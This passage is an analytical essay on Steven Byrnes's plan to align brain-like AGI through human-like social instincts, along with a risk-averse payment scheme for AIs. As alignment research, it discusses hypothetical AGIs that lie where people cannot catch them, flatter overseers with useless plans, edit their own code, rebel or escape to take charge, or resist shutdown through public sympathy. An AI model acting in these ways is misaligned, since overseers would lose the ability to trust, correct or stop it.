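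Nobody has found the friend-or-enemy cells. Byrnes models them on two groups of cells in the hypothalamus, one active when an animal is hungry and the other when it is full, which inhibit each other. He can only guess where the "thinking of a conspecific" flag might be. He considers the innate detectors and the learned predictors "rock-solid", feels "pretty good" about the empathetic simulation, and calls the specific drives much more speculative. The third version of the preprint, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), still presents the theory as a sketch. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* praises his division of the brain as "a remarkable synthesis", but a reader could accept that division without accepting this circuit.

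Most of the support for the full circuit comes from introspection and everyday life. Byrnes notes, for example, that he feels guiltiest exactly when he imagines a friend's disappointment. This is weak evidence, because he designed the theory to fit such experiences. A better test would be to find the face detector in the brainstem, see which cells it sends signals to, and study those one by one. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would help, and he thinks one could be ready within years.

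### If the cortex does not learn from scratch

The puzzle is much less severe for evolutionary psychologists such as Pinker, Cosmides and Tooby. If evolution can build some social concepts into the cortex, it can also connect them to reactions. Cosmides and Tooby's research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB) explains pride along these lines. UCSB's *Pride* starts from the fact that our foraging ancestors' survival depended on how much their group valued them. It suggests that the mind has mechanisms for estimating how an action will change that valuation, and that people experience the estimates as feelings.

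*Forms and Functions of the Self-Conscious Emotions* (Sznycer, 2019) argues that pride, shame and guilt are separate adaptations. Pride motivates people to achieve things that others value, while shame limits the damage when discreditable information gets out. Guilt leads people to make amends after giving too little weight to the welfare of someone valuable to them. On this view, Tom feels bad about Maya because he has a mechanism for repairing relationships like theirs. Byrnes would say that Tom has a much cruder circuit, which produces guilt when a friend is disappointed in him.

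Byrnes acknowledges that an opponent could take the symbol grounding problem as proof that learning from scratch is false. He doesn't accept this, because he believes he has found a way for a brain that learns from scratch to have social instincts. He also argues that evolution could not have put very specific ideas into a cortex that learns. In his comparison, no edit to an image classifier's training code would guarantee that it ends up confused about the tyres of one model of car, whatever photographs it learns from. The comparison works only if the cortex is like an untrained image classifier, which the evolutionary psychologists deny. Everyday behaviour is unlikely to settle the matter. A newborn's interest in faces, for instance, could come from built-in knowledge in the cortex or from a detector in the brainstem.

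### Three jobs for the engineers

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* divides the engineering into three jobs. The programmers must label the AGI's concepts for human emotions, so that code outside the world-model can respond to them. They must make the AGI use these concepts when it notices or thinks about people. And they must connect the resulting thoughts to reward.

Byrnes discusses three ways to do the labelling. Programmers could copy biology by giving the AGI human-like emotions of its own, so that it learns what disappointment is by being disappointed. They could also let it watch videos of people until it forms concepts that predict their behaviour, then search its world-model for the concepts that stand for emotions. Interpretability researchers have already found representations of emotion concepts in a language model and shown that these influence its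 output, which is encouraging, although a brain-like AGI's concepts would keep changing. Finally, programmers could build the concepts by hand. Byrnes suspects that this is incoherent, because they could easily list emotions, but the AGI would still have to learn how embarrassment, for example, looks and sounds and which situations cause it.

Byrnes leans towards searching for the concepts, but this raises the dilemma of whether labelled reactions should keep updating. All three approaches would benefit from a detailed model of human emotions and moods, which nobody has.

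For the second job, making the AGI apply its concepts to people, the only plausible plan Byrnes can think of is to follow the human design. Detectors for faces and voices would direct the AGI's attention to a person and that person's feelings, and it would get some reward just for paying attention to people. Ordinary machine learning can already supply the detectors, and programmers could choose what they detect. Byrnes would tune them to people and not to animals, and rely on people's own wish to see animals treated well.

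Byrnes's only plan for connecting the thoughts to reward is again the biological one. The AGI could acquire Sympathy Reward by watching a lot of YouTube videos. It could not acquire Approval Reward that way, because the people in the videos aren't thinking about the AGI. It would need live conversation, in which somebody asks for help with a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!" Programmers could use video classifiers to choose whose approval the AGI wanted, a control that parents don't have over whom their teenagers admire.

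So each job has at least one candidate method, but only the detectors work today, and nobody has a brain-like AGI to try the other methods on.

### Can the designers leave out spite?

The obvious way to leave out spite is to fix the friend-or-enemy setting at "friend". The AGI would then get no reward from anyone's suffering and would never want to pick fights. Byrnes thinks it could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims.

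Empathetic simulation is the difficult part. Tom recognises Maya's displeasure because one of his Thought Assessors has learned from his own displeasure. An AGI that had never felt spite or anger could not learn to recognise them in others in this way, and might misread a furious person. Byrnes suggests that programmers may have to include such feelings at very low levels, or only during training, though they might be able to leave them out if they labelled the emotion concepts directly. The safest option depends on details of the human circuit that nobody knows.

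Sympathy and approval are harder to separate, because on Byrnes's theory the same circuit produces both. Designers who wanted compassion without a craving for praise couldn't just delete the craving, but they could control how often the AGI met people who were thinking about it. An AGI that had only watched videos, in which nobody was thinking about it, should have only Sympathy Reward.

Byrnes sees many other human drives, including play, romantic love and the wish to be feared, as useless for AGI alignment. But he has conceded that if a single AGI ended up shaping the whole future, anything missing from its values might be missing from that future too.

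### Would a loving family be enough?

People often ask why the programmers don't just raise the AGI in a loving human family. Byrnes replies that families have tried this with wolves and chimpanzees, and that the stories often end with someone seriously injured. Yudkowsky argued more generally, in an old essay called "Detached Lever Fallacy", that children respond to kind parents by becoming kind because evolution built that response into them. A machine would have the response only if its programmers put it there, and Yudkowsky thought unconditional niceness would be easier to program.

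Jilk and colleagues (2017), in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety*, avoid this mistake. They propose working out human social instincts first, installing them in the AGI, and only then raising it in a loving family. Byrnes thinks such an upbringing would probably work but doubts that it is necessary or practical.

His practical objection is that live conversation with people would greatly slow an AGI's training. A computer chip can switch every half a nanosecond, whereas most operations in a neuron are accurate to about 5 milliseconds, which makes the chip roughly 10 million times faster. Even if an AGI were 10,000 times worse than the brain at running calculations in parallel, it could still learn 1,000 times faster than a person, though Byrnes warns that the real figure could be much lower or higher. At that speed, 20 years of experience would take about a week. But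 people cannot talk 1,000 times faster, so 5,000 hours of live conversation would take about 30 weeks, even if it went on day and night. A rival company that skipped the conversation could train 30 AGIs, one after another, in the same time.

Programmers could save time by letting ten copies of the AGI talk to ten people and then merging what the copies had learned. That would cut the 30 weeks to three, though the AGI might learn less than from one long series of conversations. They could also rely mostly on videos, which can run at any speed, and label the characters who deserve admiration. Byrnes is hopeful about this because he thinks children learn more by watching people than Western parents tend to assume. He cites the anthropologist David Lancy, who found that direct teaching is rare in most cultures. But if Approval Reward requires real people who react to the AGI, the AGI would still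 need some slow conversation.

The AGI will keep learning after its childhood, no matter how the programmers raise it. Parents can often shape a child's behaviour at home, but the child may settle into quite different habits after some years in a distant city. Byrnes suggests that, as a first approximation, an AGI's long-run behaviour will depend on its reward function and the real world, and hardly at all on its childhood. This is partly because he reads heritability research as showing that innate drives explain more of the personality differences between adults in the same culture than upbringing does. But that research compares people with fairly similar childhoods, and an AGI's childhood would be unlike any of theirs.

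Byrnes calls the approximation oversimplified. People from different cultures grow up with different ideas of a good life, and children in Romanian orphanages suffered terribly from neglect. An AGI might take irreversible actions soon after leaving its training environment, before the real world had time to change it. It might also edit its own code to make its childhood desires permanent.

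## Would those instincts still make a powerful AGI behave well?

Byrnes's main argument for social-instinct AGI is that at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He reasons that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AGI should be able to as well, and if they can't, humanity is in trouble whatever it builds. This is a good reason to think the path isn't hopeless, but it gives little basis for estimating the odds, since some people help and others make things worse. The argument also applies a claim about humanity as a whole to a single machine. If people reach a good future, billions of them will have got there together, restraining one another along the way, and nobody has seen how one kind person would act with the power to overrule everyone else.

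### Reasoning from human behaviour

In 2022 Byrnes distinguished two ways of arguing that a social-instinct AGI would be safe. If the AGI resembled people in every respect, it would behave as people do, and its makers could rely on long experience of human behaviour. He calls this argument easy and reliable, but expects nobody will be able to use it. The AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community. Its makers will probably have worked out only some of the circuits behind human instincts, perhaps the 20% that produce 80% of social behaviour. It might also have ten times as many virtual neurons as would fit in a human head.

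The makers would therefore need a theory of how innate drives and experience combine to form moral intuitions, one good enough to predict what intuitions different drives and a different life would produce. Byrnes compares this theory to a textbook that nobody has written. Tests in a sealed environment and attempts to read the AGI's mind could add some evidence, but he doubts they would be enough.

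The makers also can't assume that a more intelligent AGI would be kinder. Byrnes notes that the mathematician Emmy Noether and the physicist William Shockley were both brilliant, but Noether was a good person as far as he can tell, while Shockley was, in his opinion, far from one. Even a clear link between intelligence and morality in people would be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

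In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes proposes to begin developing the missing theory by studying why adults differ in personality. In this analogy, genes would correspond to an AGI's source code, and adult dispositions to the trained AGI. One reader who had looked into this warned that little research connects personality with genes or neuroscience, so Byrnes might have to start almost from scratch.

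### Sympathy without respect

A powerful AGI with only Sympathy Reward would have a consequentialist preference for pleasure, and could satisfy it by strapping everyone to tables and putting them on heroin drips. It could also kill everyone and fill the universe with "hedonium", hypothetical matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. Byrnes can think of worse futures, but he wants people to be able to go on living normal lives if they would like to.

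In *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, Yoshida and Man (2024) tested a simple version of such a drive by training artificial agents that each had to maintain their own well-being. In one condition, an agent could observe its partner's internal state. In the other, the partner's state directly affected the agent's own, so one agent's distress was bad for both. In three simple environments, agents helped each other only when their states were coupled. This fits Byrnes's view that knowing about somebody's suffering doesn't motivate anyone unless it also affects their reward. But such coupling would reward any improvement in the partner's state, whether or not the partner had agreed to it.

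*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) describes an agent that imagines what it would experience if it changed places with another agent, and adds the value of that experience to its own. In one test environment, agents can harm one another. In the other, an agent gets less and less benefit from hoarding resources that others could use. The method makes sense for harms like physical injury, which nearly any agent with a body would want to avoid, but an AGI that put itself in a person's place would misjudge what the person wanted wherever their preferences differed. These small environments also cannot show what an agent would do if it could rewrite the other's desires.

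Byrnes thinks that in people, Approval Reward holds sympathy in check. Part of the pride it gives them comes from how they act now, such as respecting others' wishes, whatever the outcome. He finds the effects of Approval Reward harder to predict than those of Sympathy Reward, and the effects of the two together harder still.

The optimist in his notes argues that some balance between them must work. Unlimited sympathy would lead to the heroin drips and vanishingly weak sympathy would do nothing, so somewhere in between, sympathy should do something important without overriding everything else. The pessimist grudgingly accepts this but points out that the argument isn't conclusive.

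The gap in the argument can be illustrated with invented numbers. Suppose sympathy needs a strength of 5 before the AGI would give up a fascinating experiment that endangered a town, but a strength of 3 is enough to override its respect for consent when it could give intense pleasure to eight billion people. No strength would then be safe, because the AGI would neglect the town at anything below 5 and drug the world at anything above 3. The optimist is right only if the strength needed to protect people is lower than the strength that overrides the other drives, and the failures at the two extremes don't show whether it is. Ordinary people offer some evidence for a workable range, since they wouldn't force others into a machine that simulates bliss. But they have never had such a machine, and new technology could narrow the range by putting far more pleasure at stake.

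### Slow changes in what counts as normal

A good balance might not last. The pessimist imagines an AGI that wants hedonium eventually and also wants to follow society's norms. It might gradually and unintentionally shift the norms towards hedonium without ever breaking one. The optimist replies that the AGI's sense of virtue needn't be short-sighted, and that it would notice the pattern in its own behaviour, disapprove, and stop. A single superintelligence could plan ahead, unlike human culture, which drifts because nobody is in charge of it.

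The pessimist calls this inconsistent, since virtue was supposed to be safe because it didn't aim at future outcomes. The optimist replies that an AGI could care about the whole story of its life, including both behaving decently today and leaving a good world behind. Byrnes concludes that drift is a real danger but not inevitable.

An AGI that remembers and still respects its original norms can see how far its norms have drifted, but if it judges by its current norms, each small step will look harmless. Byrnes made much the same objection to Christiano's self-correcting AGI. The designers could lock in some of the original values, such as "torture is bad", but Byrnes worries that this would prevent moral progress and that the locked values would be brittle as technology changed.

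### Whom would the AGI care about?

An AGI might be as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. It might also care about the wrong things, and spend resources on the "welfare" of teddy bears instead of people. Byrnes thinks the innate detectors settle the clear cases in humans, while less clear cases vary between people and cultures. For example, someone who regards bees as little machines may start to care about them because their friends do.

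Byrnes speculates that adults in the ancient Near East responded to realistic images as if they were alive, until the culture gradually changed between about 1300 and 800 BC. That would help explain why Mesopotamians fed and dressed their statues and took them to visit other idols. If he is right, the same instincts can lead to very different ideas of who deserves care, so choosing an AGI's detectors would not permanently determine whom it cares about. A reader of the notes pointed out that care can also fade with distance. An AGI might be devoted to its own country's security and care little about everyone else.

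Even with detectors tuned to people, the AGI could relieve its own distress at someone's suffering by deciding that the person didn't count, as humans do.

### Decency when nobody can catch you

In December 2025, Byrnes said his biggest concern about this path was that human social instincts might have good effects only under human conditions. An AGI might need to run at human speed and live in a human society with some balance of power throughout its existence, not just during training. He feared that nobody could provide those conditions.

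In his 2026 notes, Byrnes uses his own honesty to argue the point. When he is tempted to say something untrue, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. The pessimist points out that Byrnes has this thought only because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. A superintelligence could devise lies that people had no conceivable way of discovering, so nothing would stop it from lying.

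The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody schemes to brainwash a cartoon character. Byrnes then notes that he worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. But when he is confident that he is right, he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with somebody in public, even if he knows that person will think less of him. He infers that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that what he fears is failing at this. A reader suggested that even his confidence might depend on a faint expectation that his peers will eventually agree with him.

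The pessimist also says that people become unstable or behave badly when they have no social contact or hold unchecked power. The optimist's counterexample is Lee Kuan Yew, who had great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in the optimist's judgement, stayed fairly sane and humble. The saying that absolute power corrupts and the example of one statesman are both weak evidence. The optimist admits that Lee's power was never absolute. Rulers are also not a random sample of people, and those who behaved terribly may have been ruthless before they took office. Finally, every ruler has needed other people's cooperation, but a superintelligence with enough robots might not need it.

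Byrnes believes that some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but says "it's not automatic". If people do need occasional contact with others to stay decent, the optimist hopes that engineers could find the mechanism behind this and adjust it. The pessimist doubts this, because an AGI that stopped learning from real approval and disapproval would face the updating dilemma as its concepts kept changing.

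### Two routes to pride

If the designers are to rely so heavily on pride, they need to know how people come to take pride in one thing and not another. Byrnes gives the example of Bob, a proud wine connoisseur. Perhaps Bob's friends and favourite celebrities admire connoisseurs, so he became one too and enjoys imagining their approval. Byrnes calls this the "person-first" route. On the "desire-first" route, Bob starts out loving wine. Somebody who talks passionately about wine excites him, so he comes to admire that person, and then feels proud of being someone that person would admire.

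Byrnes suspects that the desire-first route also involves some direct cross-talk between thoughts. He used to attribute this part of the route to people mistakenly assuming that others share their tastes. The difference matters because a clever AGI would soon correct a mistaken belief, but cross-talk might last.

The person-first route would let designers choose whose approval the AGI wanted. But if they chose Hugh, for example, the AGI would probably learn to please him even by lying, just as it would learn from labelled lies not to get caught. On the desire-first route, designers would make the AGI hate confusion and delight in understanding. Any capable agent has reasons to avoid confusion, so these feelings alone would not make the AGI safe. Byrnes hopes they would grow into pride in being honest and clear with other people, as he thinks they did in him.

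That last step is the weakest part of the idea. Plenty of people love working things out but keep the answer to themselves or mislead their rivals about it. Byrnes's evidence is mostly his own temperament and that of others who do good work in his field, and he admits that the idea may appeal to him more because it is familiar. He also finds the idea convoluted, and says he would never have proposed it if he had known a lot about algorithms and nothing about humans. He would be surprised if the best plan for AGI were the one that imitates biology.

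### An AGI that gives advice

Byrnes's favourite candidate is a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd AGI". It could read every book and website but not change them. It would try to work out how the world should deal with superintelligence and tell people its conclusions, even if they didn't want to hear them. He thinks the public might accept this, since the AGI would do nothing objectionable and even people who dismiss the danger might be willing to ask its opinion. Limiting the AGI to giving advice would also delay some of the disruption that new technology causes to its concepts, though he thinks hard philosophical thinking could disrupt them too.

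Byrnes still expects the plan to fail, partly because of the circumstances in which it would be tried. He imagines that one team already has a powerful brain-like AGI, which needs little computing power. Other teams will have their own within a year or two, perhaps within months, and campaigns to pause AI have failed. He believes protecting the world would then require some drastic and unpalatable action. An honest AGI might tell people so, but he doubts they would believe it firmly enough to act.

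A record of good forecasts or mathematical results could make the AGI more credible. But people can check a proof, so correct proofs wouldn't show that the AGI was candid about things people couldn't check. Superhuman persuasion might also help it convince people, but would work just as well if the AGI were mistaken or lying.

The AGI would have to care about the future enough to concentrate on what matters, but not so much that it escaped and took charge. Byrnes tentatively thinks this balance is possible, since some people seem to have achieved it. However, few of those people have had a realistic chance to take charge of the world.

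Byrnes has also considered an AGI that deals with the danger by itself. He is fairly confident that it could stop rogue AGIs, but the outcome would then depend entirely on its idea of a good future. He expects that it would make itself a dictator, with luck a benevolent one that later handed power to some better process. On balance, he prefers the adviser.

### Could a cautious AGI do without kindness?

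One commenter on the notes proposed making the AGI risk-averse, whatever its other values. The idea comes from Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), in which William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley suggest training AIs so that each extra dollar is worth less to them than the one before. Their example is an AI that values having *w* dollars at 1 − e^(−0.01*w*), a value that rises quickly and then levels off just below 1.

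Suppose this AI could rebel, with a 50% chance of gaining the universe and a 50% chance of ending up with nothing. Rebellion is worth about 0.5 to it. If it cooperates, it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay it *x* dollars, so cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01*x*)). $394 is enough to bring this above 0.5. An AI that valued every dollar equally would demand more than half the universe.

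Byrnes objected that this doesn't help when people need advice they can't check. Suppose they ask for a plan to prevent a rogue superintelligence and pay $500 only if they like it. A flattering but useless plan earns the AI a guaranteed $500 before the rogue superintelligence destroys it along with everyone else. An honest plan earns the money and saves the AI only if people accept it. If the chance of that is below 50%, rebellion is a better bet than honesty. Making the AI care more about a guaranteed $500 only makes flattery more attractive.

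In the discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, Thornley replied that people should pay the AI the $500 whether or not they adopt its plan, as long as they don't catch it doing anything suspicious. If they survive and later approve of its work, they should add a bonus. The AI then gains nothing from flattery and might earn more by giving honest advice. But $500 takes this AI 99.3% of the way to its maximum satisfaction, so even an enormous bonus could add only the remaining 0.7%. Thornley agreed that the AI would therefore avoid any plan that carried a 0.7% risk of losing its basic payment. He suggested making that payment almost unconditional, or reducing it to as little as $100, which the AI would still prefer to a 63% chance of successful rebellion. He also accepted that an AI might sincerely look for a good plan and fail to find one.

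Forethought acknowledges that the deal works only while the AI thinks it is more likely to be paid than to win. An AGI that was almost certain to win would rebel whatever people offered, and designers would most need that AGI to be kind. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI afraid of getting caught will wait until it has a really good plan. Thornley wants developers to train for good motives as well and treat risk aversion as a failsafe. He hopes that paid AIs of more modest ability could help people align the extremely powerful ones that come later.

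### Competition and the welfare of AGIs

If the world had many AGIs, competition could undermine both paths. A controlled AGI would probably act cautiously and wait for human approval, so a company could get ahead by loosening its control a little, and others would follow. Makers of social-instinct AGIs would have a similar incentive to replace generous machines with selfish, ruthlessly competitive ones. Byrnes has since come to expect a single dominant superintelligence. That would leave less time for competition to have these effects, but it would make any fault in that AGI's motives much harder to correct.

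Byrnes also believes that brain-like AGIs would be conscious on either path, even if their designers tried to prevent it. In that case their suffering would matter, and an AGI that craved approval might suffer from rejection as people do. Yudkowsky argued against creating conscious AIs in his 2008 essay "Can't Unbirth a Child". Byrnes has no firm answer, but if AGIs wiped out humanity, he might prefer them to have something like human social instincts, because they would be more likely to carry human values into the future.

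Byrnes expects the public to care about charming AGIs with cute animated faces, and to want rights and independence for them, whatever philosophers decide about consciousness. If an engineer then needed to switch off a faulty AGI, many people might object.
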